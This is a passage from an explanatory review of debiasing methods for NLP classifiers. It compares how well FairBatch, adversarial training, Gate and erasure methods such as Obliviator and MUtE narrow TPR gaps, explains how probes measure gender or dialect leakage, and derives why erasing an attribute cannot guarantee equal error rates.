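FairBatch and EO-GLB target differences in error between groups and don't try to hide the group. FairBatch adjusts how often training draws examples from each group, based on how unequal the current predictions are. EO-GLB, which comes from *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, penalises the network when its training loss differs between groups within a class. Gate goes further and gives the network the group label as an input, so it needs the gender of everyone whose profession it predicts. It also balances the training data so that the network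 doesn't learn a false link between group and task.

Shen and colleagues' own methods, Con-DP and Con-EO, are contrastive, meaning that they pull some pairs of vectors together and push others apart. Both keep the vectors for people in the same profession close together. Con-DP mixes the vectors for women and men across the whole dataset, while Con-EO mixes them within each profession.

| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: RMS gap | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: RMS gap |
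|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 72.3% | 0.388 | 82.3% | 0.149 |
| INLP | 73.3% | 0.144 | 82.3% | 0.114 |
| Adversarial | 75.6% | 0.096 | 81.9% | 0.094 |
| FairBatch | 75.1% | 0.094 | 82.2% | 0.105 |
| EO-GLB | 75.2% | 0.099 | 81.7% | 0.116 |
| Gate | 76.2% | 0.099 | 83.7% | 0.096 |
| Con-DP | 75.8% | 0.119 | 82.1% | 0.157 |
| Con-EO | 74.1% | 0.159 | 81.8% | 0.148 |

On the tweets, four quite different methods have gaps between 0.094 and 0.099. Their scores varied by 0.004 to 0.015 between training runs, so their order means little. All four also gained about three or four points of accuracy, which is possible because the test tweets are balanced.

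Debiasing narrows the gap less for the biographies, where the lowest gap is 37% below the untreated one, compared with 76% for the tweets. The loss in accuracy is also small, at most 0.6 points, and Gate gained 1.4. FairBatch and Gate do about as well as adversarial training although neither tries to remove gender from the vectors, so a method doesn't have to remove gender to narrow the gap.

The contrastive methods worked on the tweets but failed on the biographies, where Con-DP slightly widened the gap. Shen and colleagues suspected that the number of classes was the cause, so they made smaller versions of the dataset with two to eight professions. The contrastive methods were among the best with two professions and the worst with eight.

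The kind of debiasing is a poor guide to how a method will score. On the biographies, the adversarial method in Zhou and colleagues' comparison had a smaller gap than Shen and colleagues' version (0.061 against 0.094), but its accuracy was also much lower (60.2% against 81.9%).

### Nonlinear erasure

INLP leaves information that a nonlinear classifier can use, so later work has tried to remove every kind of dependence on the protected attribute. Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For $n$ texts, the estimate is

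$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

The table $K$ gives the similarity of each pair of vectors, the table $L$ gives the similarity of their group labels, and $H$ centres both tables by subtracting averages. The result is high if texts with similar vectors tend to belong to the same group. With a suitable measure of similarity, the true value is zero only if the vectors are independent of the group.

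Obliviator trains a small network to lower the HSIC between the new vectors and the group while keeping it high between the new vectors and the original ones. The supervised form also keeps the HSIC with the task labels high. Obliviator then realigns the vectors to bring out useful information and repeats the process, erasing a little more each time.

This cut BERT's gap on the biographies from 0.157 to 0.046, the largest reduction of any method here. A perfectly fair classifier would show a gap of about 0.04 on this test from sampling error alone, so there is little left to remove. For DeepSeek, a much larger language model, the gap fell from 0.152 to 0.066.

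Akbari and colleagues don't report the accuracy that goes with these gaps. In Simai and colleagues' comparison, profession accuracy with untreated BERT vectors was about 80%. Once Obliviator had changed the vectors so that a probe could barely predict gender from them, accuracy was about 56% when Obliviator didn't use profession labels and 61% when it did. If the published gaps come from a similar stage, debiasing lowered accuracy by around 20 points.

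Simai and colleagues' own method, from October 2026, keeps about 74% at the same stage, even though it doesn't use profession labels. It is an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The first compresses the original vector into a new one, and the second reconstructs the original from the new vector and the person's gender. Since the second network receives the gender separately, the new vector only needs to contain the rest of the information. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a weighted HSIC penalty for dependence on gender.

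The advantage also appears with other encoders. On DeepSeek's vectors, the method keeps 76%, while Obliviator keeps between 50% and 70%. Much of Obliviator's accuracy loss therefore comes from how Obliviator works, not from erasing gender itself. However, these comparisons set accuracy against how well a probe can guess gender, and they don't show how far the TPR gap falls on the biographies. For DIAL-Sentiment, one of the tweet datasets, Simai and colleagues report a better balance of accuracy and gap than Obliviator's.

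*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) predicts which group a vector belongs to, then applies a transformation fitted to that group. The transformations are designed to give both groups the same bell-shaped distribution, but wrong predictions make the match imperfect. Each transformation is reversible, so in principle it rearranges information within a group without destroying it. Saillenfest compared MUtE with two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM.

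| Method | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: RMS gap | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 80.0% | 0.164 | 75.8% | 0.156 |
| FaRM | 55.4% | 0.082 | 73.3% | 0.079 |
| KRaM | 51.2% | 0.056 | 73.1% | 0.084 |
| MUtE | 70.2% | 0.091 | 71.0% | 0.094 |

MUtE keeps far more accuracy on the biographies than the other two methods, but on the tweets it does worse than both by either score. The starting gap is low because these tweets have no added skew.

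Because its transformations are reversible, MUtE can also estimate what a woman's vector would be if she were a man, by sending it through the women's transformation and back through the men's. Saillenfest trained a profession classifier on 50,000 original vectors and 50,000 such counterparts. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.1% and the gap from 0.171 to 0.105. The remaining gap is slightly larger than when MUtE erases gender, but the loss in accuracy is only about a quarter as large. Once trained, the classifier runs on unaltered vectors.

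KINDER is milder than any of these. It maps the vectors into a space where nonlinear differences become linear, computes averages and similar statistics for each group, and projects away the directions in which the groups differ. On the biographies, accuracy rose from 80.9% to 81.9%, but the gap fell only from 0.162 to 0.152. On the tweets, the gap fell from about 0.18 to 0.141, and accuracy dropped by 0.9 points.

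Erasure appears to lose more accuracy than methods that train for fairness. On the biographies, MUtE lost ten points of accuracy in reaching a gap of 0.091, while Shen and colleagues' adversarial network lost less than half a point in reaching 0.094. But that network was trained with the profession labels and for that task alone. MUtE and the unsupervised form of Obliviator don't use those labels, and are meant to produce vectors that other people can use for tasks not yet specified. The extra loss of accuracy is justified only if the vectors are fairer on those other tasks.

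### Who loses when the gap closes

The gap alone doesn't show whether debiasing helped one group or harmed the other, but Akbari and colleagues published enough figures to tell for tweets with 80% skew. They recorded Obliviator's results at several stages of erasure, defined by how accurately their best probe could still predict the dialect.

| Probe's accuracy on dialect | Accuracy on sentiment | RMS gap | Happy AAE and sad SAE tweets | Sad AAE and happy SAE tweets |
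|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 72.4% | 0.382 | 91% | 54% |
| 75% | 70.4% | 0.235 | 82% | 59% |
| 65% | 64.1% | 0.092 | 65% | 63% |
| 55% | 57.8% | 0.092 | 61% | 54% |

The last two columns are estimates of the share of these tweets that the classifier gets right, assuming a balanced test set. The first is for tweets that fit the pattern in the training data, and is calculated as overall accuracy plus half the difference in "happy" answers between the dialects. The second is for tweets that go against the pattern, and is calculated as overall accuracy minus half that difference.

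Down to the third row, erasure helps the tweets that the untreated classifier treated worst, whose accuracy rises from 54% to 63%. The others lose much more, falling from 91% to 65%. The final stage helps nobody. Both kinds of tweet do worse than in the row above, and the gap doesn't shrink at all. (If the small remaining difference between the dialects has changed direction, the two figures in the last row swap places, but both are still lower than before.)

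Most of the gap that remains in the third row comes from a difference in accuracy. The classifier is about 9 points more accurate on one dialect than on the other, up from about 7 points before erasure. The skew, which is the classifier's tendency to answer "happy" more often for one dialect, has dropped from 37.5 points to 2.

The skew also explains the large loss of accuracy. When Akbari and colleagues removed dialect information until dialect could be identified only 55% of the time, accuracy on mood fell by just 0.9 points for tweets without skew. The loss grew to 6 points at 60% skew, 11 at 70% and 14.6 at 80%. In strongly skewed data, mood predicts dialect, so removing information about one also removes much of the information about the other. If a classifier is right about mood 58% of the time regardless of dialect, its answers alone would identify the dialect of 55% of tweets at 80%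 skew (0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2).

FairBatch narrows the gap differently. Shen and colleagues' untreated classifier started from almost the same point as Akbari and colleagues', with an accuracy of 72.3% and a gap of 0.388. With FairBatch, it correctly classifies at least 70% of the tweets that go against the pattern, by the same calculation. Its gap falls to 0.094, practically the same as Obliviator's at its third stage, so the gap alone doesn't distinguish the two methods.

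In the 2023 paper that introduced xGAP-Debias, some existing methods closed the gap between groups by performing worse for every group. A drop in overall accuracy is a warning sign, but only separate figures for each group can show which groups lost accuracy.

### How papers pick a winner

Most methods have a setting that trades accuracy against fairness, such as the number of rounds in INLP or $\lambda$ in adversarial training. A comparison therefore needs a rule for choosing one version of each method. Shen and colleagues chose the version with the smallest distance to the optimum (DTO), the straight-line distance from a result to an imaginary classifier with 100% accuracy and no gap. With both measured in percentage points,

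$$\mathrm{DTO} = \sqrt{(100 - \text{accuracy})^2 + \text{gap}^2}$$

For Gate on the tweets, the DTO is $\sqrt{23.8^2 + 9.9^2}$, or 25.8, compared with 47.7 for the untreated classifier. Shen and colleagues ran all their experiments in fairlib, a software library by several of the same researchers that trains, debiases and scores classifiers. Using one library throughout removes many accidental differences between methods, such as different data splits or amounts of tuning, but it doesn't remove the judgement built into the DTO.

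That judgement is about how much accuracy is worth. Near Gate's result, one point of accuracy changes the DTO as much as 2.4 points of gap, because accuracy is further from 100% than the gap is from zero. But no classifier gets near 100% on these tweets, whose emoji labels are noisy. If the ideal accuracy were 76.2%, the best that any method achieved, Gate would drop from first place to third, with a distance of 9.9, compared with 9.5 for FairBatch and 9.6 for adversarial training.

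Some well-known results also look poor when measured by DTO. In its original test on BERT vectors of the biographies, INLP halved the gap and lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, but its DTO was 26.6, slightly worse than the 26.5 for the untreated vectors. Nonlinear erasure methods do worse still. From Saillenfest's figures for the biographies, the DTO is 25.9 without debiasing, 31.2 for MUtE, 45.3 for FaRM and 49.1 for KRaM. KRaM leaves the smallest gap and MUtE is the most accurate of the three methods, but the untreated vectors have the best DTO.

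Akbari et al. and Simai et al. avoid choosing one version by plotting a trade-off curve, which shows the accuracy that remains at each level of erasure. If one method's curve is higher everywhere, that method is better however much the reader values accuracy. But their main curves have the probe's accuracy on the horizontal axis, not the gap. On the skewed tweets, Obliviator's gap stopped shrinking when the probe was still 65% accurate, so the last part of such a curve can make a method look better because of erasure that doesn't change the gap.

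The choice of fairness score can also change which method ranks higher. On biographies encoded with BERT, Obliviator's gap is half of MUtE's (0.046 against 0.091), but MUtE appears to do slightly better on demographic parity once both scores are on the same scale. Obliviator reports 0.0147, which appears to be an average over the 28 professions, and MUtE reports 0.391, which appears to be a sum, since their scores for untreated vectors (0.0204 and 0.572) differ by a factor of 28. Dividing MUtE's figure by 28 gives 0.0140.

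## Checking whether the attribute can still be recovered

Fairness scores depend only on a classifier's decisions, so researchers train probes to test whether the protected attribute can still be predicted from the vectors. They call a probe's accuracy leakage. Many papers treat low leakage as a sign that decisions based on the vectors will be fair, but the evidence for this is weak. High leakage can still indicate a risk of bias in the next classifier trained on the same vectors.

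### How a probe works

1. Finish the debiasing and freeze it, so that the vectors no longer change.
2. Compute the altered vectors of the training texts and store them with each text's group label.
3. Train a new classifier to predict the group from these vectors. It gets neither the texts nor the weights of any classifier that took part in the debiasing.
4. Predict the group for held-out texts.
5. Compare the accuracy with that of guessing, and with that of a probe trained on the original vectors.

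On the biographies, always answering "man" is right about 54% of the time, but guessing gender from the profession alone is right 63% of the time, by Han and colleagues' counts. Vectors that contained only the profession would therefore still have a leakage of 63%. If a probe scores much less than that, either the probe is weak or the vectors have lost information about profession too.

The skewed tweets have the same problem, because a probe could predict dialect fairly well just by predicting sentiment. Elazar and Goldberg avoided this by training and testing their probes on balanced tweets.

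A linear probe can use only a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, while a nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can also use products of those numbers. Suppose that women's vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so a logistic regression ends up with weights of zero and does no better than guessing. A network that learns to multiply the two numbers gets 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so it classifies every vector correctly.

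### The first warnings

Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018 why checking for removal requires a new probe. They trained encoders to predict a tweet's sentiment, or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict its author's dialect, gender or age from the encoder's vectors. The adversary's accuracy ended up around 50%, as it would if the attribute had been completely removed. They then froze each encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets.

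| Task and attribute | New probe, no adversarial training | New probe, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, dialect | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, dialect | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the first row, the adversary scored 49.0%. On another 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training, the probe reached 59.7%. This is probably because the encoder only has to defeat the adversary's current weights. It can do that by encoding dialect differently, in a way that a probe trained from scratch can still learn.

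Elazar and Goldberg ruled out the possibility that the training had removed dialect only from the training tweets. They trained new probes on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the rest, and the probes still predicted dialect with 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy across the four pairs. Rare words may be part of the problem. The tweets whose dialect the probes consistently predicted correctly contained rarer words than the others, and the encoder may have seen such words too seldom to learn to hide them.

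For sentiment and dialect, neither enlarging the adversary nor giving it more weight lowered the leakage. Using five adversaries at once lowered it from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. Elazar and Goldberg advised researchers not to trust the adversary's own score and to check for leakage with a separately trained probe, preferably on unseen data.

A year later, *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) gave a similar warning about word vectors. Two debiasing methods had greatly reduced gender bias as they defined it, which was by how far a word's vector points towards "he" or "she". But words that had similar biases before debiasing still lay close together. "Nurse" and "receptionist", for instance, could both score zero for gender and still be neighbours. The distances between these words were enough to recover their old bias, so the paper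 concluded that the methods mostly hid it.

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated these tests on word vectors after applying INLP, their method of removing one direction after another until linear classifiers fail to recover the attribute. They ran 35 rounds of removal and used thousands of words that originally leaned male or female.

| Test | Before INLP | After INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe | 100% | 49.3% |
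| Overlap between gender and two automatically found clusters | 100% | 0.31% |
| Correlation between a profession word's original bias and its neighbours' | 0.852 | 0.734 |

The first two tests detect no remaining gender information, but the third, from Gonen and Goldberg, shows that most of the pattern is still there. A neural network with one hidden layer could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues had expected this, since INLP only protects against linear classifiers.

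### What a failed probe proves

They also tried the nonlinear probe that Gonen and Goldberg had used, a support vector machine with curved boundaries, and it did no better than chance. Another nonlinear probe recovers gender from the same vectors 85% of the time, so someone who had tried only the support vector machine would have reported that a nonlinear probe couldn't find it.

A successful probe proves that the information is there, but a failed one shows only that one type of classifier, trained in a certain way on a certain amount of data, failed to detect it. Measured leakage is therefore a lower bound on what someone could recover. This is also true of linear probes. In the example with four vectors, a straight line that cuts off the point (1, 1) would classify three of the four correctly, but logistic regression doesn't produce that line because its training doesn't directly minimise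 the number of mistakes.

Shen and colleagues checked how much the probe's design matters by training nine probes on the same untreated vectors. The eight neural networks, which differed in size and type, scored between 87.0% and 87.9% on the tweets and between 97.8% and 98.0% on the biographies. The linear probe scored only slightly lower, at 84.8% and 96.6%.

The choice of probe seems to matter much more after INLP. In *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (2021), Shen, Han and colleagues used a linear probe and measured 68.2% leakage on the tweets after INLP. In 2022 they used a nonlinear probe and measured 86.7%, barely below the 87.9% for untreated vectors. The probe may not account for the whole difference, because these were separate runs of INLP and the 2022 version narrowed the gap far more. But the untreated vectors scored about the same in both years, so the probe is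 the most likely cause.

### Measuring how hard the attribute is to find

Accuracy doesn't show how much data a probe needed. If one probe learns to predict gender from 100 biographies and another needs 10,000 to do equally well, gender is easier to extract from the vectors the first probe used. Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that combines accuracy and effort. The measure builds on the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), the best explanation of some data is roughly the one that describes it most briefly.

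If two people have the vectors but only one has the gender labels, the description length is the number of bits she must send for the other to know every label. Each label takes one bit if the vectors are no help, and the labels take fewer bits if a probe can predict them. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct, and large when it is confident and wrong.

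The online code is one of two standard ways to calculate this for neural networks, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes it in its account of such probes. The sender divides the labels into blocks and sends the first block at one bit per label. Both people then train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, use it to predict the next block, and repeat. If $t_i$ is the number of labels sent after block $i$, and $p_i$ is the probe trained on them, the total for $S$ blocks is

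$$L = t_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{n=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} -\log_2 p_i(z_n \mid x_n)$$

where $x_n$ is a vector and $z_n$ its label. The table works this out for 800 biographies and two invented sets of vectors, A and B. For simplicity, the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

| Labels | Probe trained on | A: probability of correct label | A: bits | B: probability of correct label | B: bits |
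|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 50% | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 80% | 32 | 50% | 100 |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 90% | 30 | 60% | 147 |
| 401–800 | 400 labels | 95% | 30 | 95% | 30 |
| Total | | | 192 | | 377 |

The two probes are equally accurate by the last block, so accuracy alone would show no difference. But B's labels need almost twice as many bits, because its probe needed more examples to predict gender well. Dividing the 800 bits of the plain code by each total gives the compression, which is 4.2 for A and 2.1 for B. Higher compression means the attribute is easier to extract.

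### Eight classifiers on two tests

Leakage matters for fairness only if it goes together with unequal errors, as many debiasing methods assume it does. Shen and colleagues tested this assumption in 2022 by comparing one untreated classifier with seven debiased ones, training each five times per dataset. To measure leakage, they trained a nonlinear probe on the last hidden layer of every network. They expected leakage and unequal errors to be fairly strongly linked, because both were measured on the same network and the same task.

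| Method | Tweets: leakage | Tweets: RMS gap | Biographies: leakage | Biographies: RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 87.9% | 0.388 | 98.0% | 0.149 |
| INLP | 86.7% | 0.144 | 97.6% | 0.114 |
| Adversarial | 78.8% | 0.096 | 88.6% | 0.094 |
| FairBatch | 88.4% | 0.094 | 98.0% | 0.105 |
| EO-GLB | 85.7% | 0.099 | 97.2% | 0.116 |
| Gate | 100% | 0.099 | 100% | 0.096 |
| Con-DP | 54.2% | 0.119 | 76.3% | 0.157 |
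| Con-EO | 80.1% | 0.159 | 84.9% | 0.148 |

Gate feeds the group label directly into the network, so the probe recovers it every time. Even so, Gate's gap is within 0.005 of the smallest on both tests. FairBatch cut the gap on the tweets by three quarters without lowering leakage. Con-DP had the lowest leakage on the biographies but also the largest gap, although its gap differs from the untreated classifier's by no more than the usual variation between runs.

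Shen and colleagues then calculated the correlation between fair representations (low leakage) and fair decisions (a small gap). It was 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies, so on the biographies, networks that leaked more tended to make slightly fairer decisions.

These two numbers are weaker evidence than the individual cases. The researchers sorted the methods into five groups, fitted a normal distribution to each method's five runs and drew 20,000 artificial points per group. These points add no information about other methods, so the result still depends heavily on which methods the study included. The correlation on the biographies is −0.58 when calculated directly from the eight averages in the table, but +0.34 without the two contrastive methods, Con-DP and Con-EO. These figures are too unstable to support a general law, but Gate alone shows that a classifier can be comparatively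 fair even when the attribute can still be recovered from its vectors.

Probing the classifier's output instead of its hidden layer doesn't help much either. Shen and colleagues (2021) trained a linear probe on the 28 profession scores that the classifier computes for each biography, and it identified gender with 92.7% accuracy. INLP lowered this to 67.0%, not far above the 63% achievable from profession alone, but the gap fell only from 0.167 to 0.155.

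### Retraining only the last layer

Orgad and colleagues tested what happens when someone trains another classifier on the same encoder. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on biographies subsampled to balance the genders, and separately on oversampled and scrubbed ones. They then froze each encoder and trained a new classification layer on the original biographies.

The online code and a linear probe were used to measure how easily gender could be extracted. The table also gives the correlation between a profession's TPR gap and its share of women, and the sum of the absolute TPR gaps.

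| Training data | Compression | Correlation, first classifier | Correlation, new last layer | Sum of gaps, first classifier | Sum of gaps, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 2.15 | 2.59 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.16 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 2.02 | 1.99 |

Subsampling initially looked by far the most effective, but its compression was not significantly lower than the untreated model's. With the new layer, its sum of gaps rose about two thirds of the way back to the untreated level, so the encoder had kept some of the improvement. Scrubbing initially looked much less effective, but it made gender the hardest to extract, and its scores hardly changed after retraining. Oversampling doubled the compression and had the largest gaps of all after retraining.

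Another experiment shows how much the classification layer alone can change the correlation. Orgad and colleagues left the released RoBERTa model unchanged and trained only a classification layer on top of it. The correlation was 0.84 with the original biographies and 0.16 with the subsampled ones. The encoder was the same in both cases, so its vectors contained the same amount of gender information.

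This also explains why Shen and colleagues found so little. A classifier trained on subsampled data gains little from using gender, however easy gender is to extract. Using gender does help on the original data, so a classifier trained later on the same vectors tends to pick it up again. The two studies agree where they measure the same thing. Compression explained only about 5% of the variation in the sum of TPR gaps between Orgad and colleagues' models before retraining ($r^2 = 0.049$), and 45% after. For the sufficiency score, which compares how trustworthy a predicted profession is for women and for men, $r^2$ rose from 0.202 to 0.567.

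So leakage is a poor guide to how fair the current classifier is, but it gives a rough indication of how fair a retrained one will be. With DeBERTa, another encoder, $r^2$ after retraining was only 0.200 for the sum of TPR gaps and 0.250 for sufficiency. With RoBERTa, compression was less closely related to one of the nine bias scores, the sum of false positive gaps, after retraining than before. The new layer also predicted the same professions from the same kind of text, which is the easiest case for judging future fairness from leakage.

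Compression, like accuracy, needs a baseline. A RoBERTa with random weights scored 5.61, higher than the 4.12 of the model fine-tuned on the original biographies. Presumably its representations still reflect whether a text contains "he" or "she". The released RoBERTa scored 10.12 before fine-tuning, so training it to predict professions made gender harder to extract even without debiasing.

### Probing the same model on other texts

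The link between compression and bias disappeared when Orgad and Belinkov measured compression on different texts. They kept the bias scores from the biographies but probed the models on WinoBias, a set of sentences that each mention two professions and a pronoun. The $r^2$ between compression and sufficiency fell from 0.567 to 0.025, and none of the other bias scores correlated with compression either.

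Part of the reason may be that the probe was predicting different things on the two datasets. On the biographies, it predicts the gender of a particular person. When Orgad and colleagues probed WinoBias, they hid the pronouns and had the probe predict the gender that people stereotypically associate with a profession. An encoder's representations could easily contain one kind of information without the other.

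Some models had to work out which profession a WinoBias pronoun refers to. For these models, even before retraining, compression explained 82% of the variation in how much better they did on stereotypical sentences than on the others. In this task, the probe was measuring almost the same association that causes the errors. Anyone using leakage as a warning should therefore measure it on the kind of text the next classifier will receive, and for the attribute that could bias it.

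### How recent papers report leakage

Recent papers on erasure tend to use nonlinear probes and to report leakage alongside the TPR gap. Akbari and colleagues and Simai and colleagues both plot task accuracy against the accuracy of a probe. Saillenfest and Lemberger give a nonlinear probe's accuracy and a description length in kilobits (thousands of bits). Their method, LEOPARD, projects the vectors onto a chosen number of dimensions in which the two groups' distributions are as similar as possible. These are some of their results for the biographies:

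| Vectors | Probe accuracy | Description length | Profession accuracy | RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 99.4% | 2.7 | 79.5% | 0.156 |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 236.9 | 55.6% | 0.073 |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 211.8 | 51.4% | 0.065 |
| LEOPARD, 10 dimensions | 58.8% | 193.4 | 53.4% | 0.066 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 193.5 | 54.1% | 0.082 |

The 50-dimension version first removes the information a linear classifier could use. It has the lowest probe accuracy of the four erased versions but the largest gap. All four probe accuracies are below the 63% a probe could reach from the profession alone, which is consistent with the large loss of accuracy on the profession task.

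The two measures of leakage also rank the methods differently. LEOPARD with 50 dimensions erases the most by probe accuracy and FaRM is tied for the least, but FaRM erases the most by description length.

The description lengths suggest that the accuracy probe missed some information about the attribute. If the code covered all of the roughly 260,000 training biographies, 193.5 kilobits is about 0.75 bits per label. For a label with two possible values, the average code length in bits is at least twice the error rate of the best possible classifier. That classifier would then be right at least about 62% of the time, while the probe that Saillenfest and Lemberger reported was right 54% of the time.

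The description lengths for the tweets have a different problem. Sending the dialect labels for all 176,000 tweets at one bit each would take 176 kilobits, but the reported lengths after erasure are between 309 and 336 kilobits. A probe needs that many bits only if it is often confidently wrong, so differences between methods in this range may reflect how badly the probe overfitted as much as how much dialect information remains.

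Within one method, leakage and the gap tend to fall together. When Saillenfest and Lemberger reduced the number of dimensions LEOPARD kept from 75 to 50 to 15, its gap on the tweets fell from 0.101 to 0.069 to 0.051. A curve for a single method can therefore make leakage look like a good stand-in for fairness, even though leakage ranks different methods poorly.

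## Why removing the attribute does not guarantee equal error rates

Gender is fully recoverable from Gate's vectors, yet its TPR gap is small. Conversely, if a method removed gender completely, women and men would receive each label equally often, but their true positive rates could still differ. When women and men hold a profession at different rates, equal prediction rates can conflict with equal error rates.

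### What complete erasure guarantees

Let $Z$ be the representation, $A$ the group and $h$ any classifier that receives only $Z$. After complete erasure, $Z$ has the same distribution for women and men. The classifier answers "surgeon" for all vectors in some region $R$, so

$$P(h(Z)=\text{surgeon} \mid A=1) = P(Z \in R \mid A=1) = P(Z \in R \mid A=0) = P(h(Z)=\text{surgeon} \mid A=0)$$

This is demographic parity, and it holds for every classifier and every task on the same population.

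Partial erasure gives a weaker guarantee. The shares of women and men who receive a given answer can't differ by more than the total variation distance between the distributions of their vectors. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. *Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) relates it to the balanced accuracy of the best possible probe, which is the average of its accuracy on women and on men. If that average is 55%, the distance is 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.1, so the shares differ by at most 10 percentage points. A trained probe may be less accurate than the best possible one, so its accuracy doesn't guarantee a limit on the difference.

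If a classifier's predictions differ by group, erasure was incomplete. After Saillenfest and Lemberger reduced the biographies to 50 dimensions, their probe predicted gender with 54.1% accuracy, barely better than always answering "man". But the differences in how often women and men were assigned each of the 28 professions still added up to 0.29. Half of that sum is the total variation distance, 0.145, which is enough to predict gender from the predicted profession alone with a balanced accuracy of about 57%. The profession classifier therefore used some gender information that the probe missed.

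Even perfect erasure doesn't guarantee equal true positive rates, because those rates compare only people who share a true class. Suppose half the women and half the men are surgeons, and each person's vector is a single number. Among women, the number is 1 for surgeons and 0 for everyone else. Among men, it is 0 for surgeons and 1 for everyone else. Half of each group has a 1, so knowing the number doesn't help predict gender. But a classifier that predicts "surgeon" for every 1 finds all the female surgeons and none of the male ones.

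That classifier is right only half the time, so it isn't useful. Useful classifiers can have unequal error rates because women and men hold some professions at different rates.

### A minimum number of errors

Suppose half the women and a tenth of the men hold a certain job, and a classifier selects the same share $s$ of each group as job holders. In a group where a share $p$ holds the job, let $FN$ be the share of the group that the classifier wrongly leaves out and $FP$ the share it wrongly selects. Then $s = p - FN + FP$, so the group's error rate, $FN + FP$, is at least $|s - p|$. Adding the two groups gives

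$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{women}} + \mathrm{Err}_{\text{men}} \ge |0.5 - s| + |s - 0.1| \ge 0.4$$

The last step holds because the distances from $s$ to 0.5 and to 0.1 add up to at least the distance between 0.5 and 0.1. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved the general result in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. Under demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates (the share of each group that truly belongs to the class), whatever encoder or debiasing method is used.

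The table shows the best a classifier could do at three selection rates, with 100 women and 100 men.

| Share selected | TPR, women | TPR, men | FPR, women | FPR, men | Errors, women | Errors, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 40 | 0 |
| 30% | 60% | 100% | 0% | 22% | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 44% | 0 | 40 |

Demographic parity holds in every row. When the classifier selects 50% of women and 50% of men, the true positive rates are equal but the false positive rates are 44 points apart. When it selects 30% of each group, it makes the same number of errors for women and men, but the true positive rates are 40 points apart.

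When base rates differ, complete erasure rules out equalised odds for any classifier that has learned something about the task. In this example, if both groups had the same true positive rate $t$ and the same false positive rate $f$, the classifier would select $0.5t + 0.5f$ of the women and $0.1t + 0.9f$ of the men. Complete erasure requires these rates to be equal, which happens only if $t = f$, meaning that the classifier selects job holders no more often than anyone else.

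Zhao and Gordon also tested adversarial training on census data, where 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earned at least $50,000 a year. With a moderately strong adversary, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners fell from 18.9 to 3.2 percentage points, while the overall error rate rose only from 15.7% to 16.6%. But the gap between men's and women's error rates fell only from 11.5 to 10.6 points. With a stronger adversary, the overall error rate was 20.1% and the gap in error rates was 11.2 points.

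Erasure provably makes the groups' overall error rates similar if the labels contain little noise and the same rule links people's features to the correct answer in both groups. But the 30% row shows that overall error rates can match while the true positive rates are far apart.

For the biographies, the same proof works with the total variation distance between women's and men's professions in place of the difference in base rates. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022) reports results that let us roughly estimate this distance. Its fine-tuned BERT predicted professions with an F1 of 99.9, presumably because the job titles were still in the texts. The predictions for women and men differed by a total of 0.46 across professions, which must be close to the true difference. The total variation distance is half of that, about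 0.23, so under demographic parity the error rates for women and men must add up to at least about 23 points.

Women are about 46% of the people in the data, so a classifier that made all its errors on women could still be about 89% accurate. Several nonlinear erasure methods reduced accuracy from about 80% to between 50% and 60%, which is a larger loss than the bound alone can explain.

### Erasing dialect from skewed tweets

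At 80% skew, 80% of the AAE tweets are happy, compared with 20% of the SAE tweets. The bound is therefore 0.6, and since the dialects are equally common, a classifier with demographic parity can be at most 70% accurate. Ravfogel and colleagues measured 84% accuracy before debiasing, on test tweets that probably had this skew. Full parity on those tweets would have lowered accuracy by at least 14 points with any method.

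Most later studies test on balanced tweets, where the base rates are equal and the bound disappears. But a debiasing method still learns what to erase from the skewed training tweets, and parity on those tweets can itself create a gap on balanced ones. Let $k$ be the true positive rate for "happy" minus the false positive rate, and suppose it is the same for both dialects. With $t_A$ and $t_S$ as the true positive rates for happy AAE and SAE tweets, parity on the skewed tweets requires

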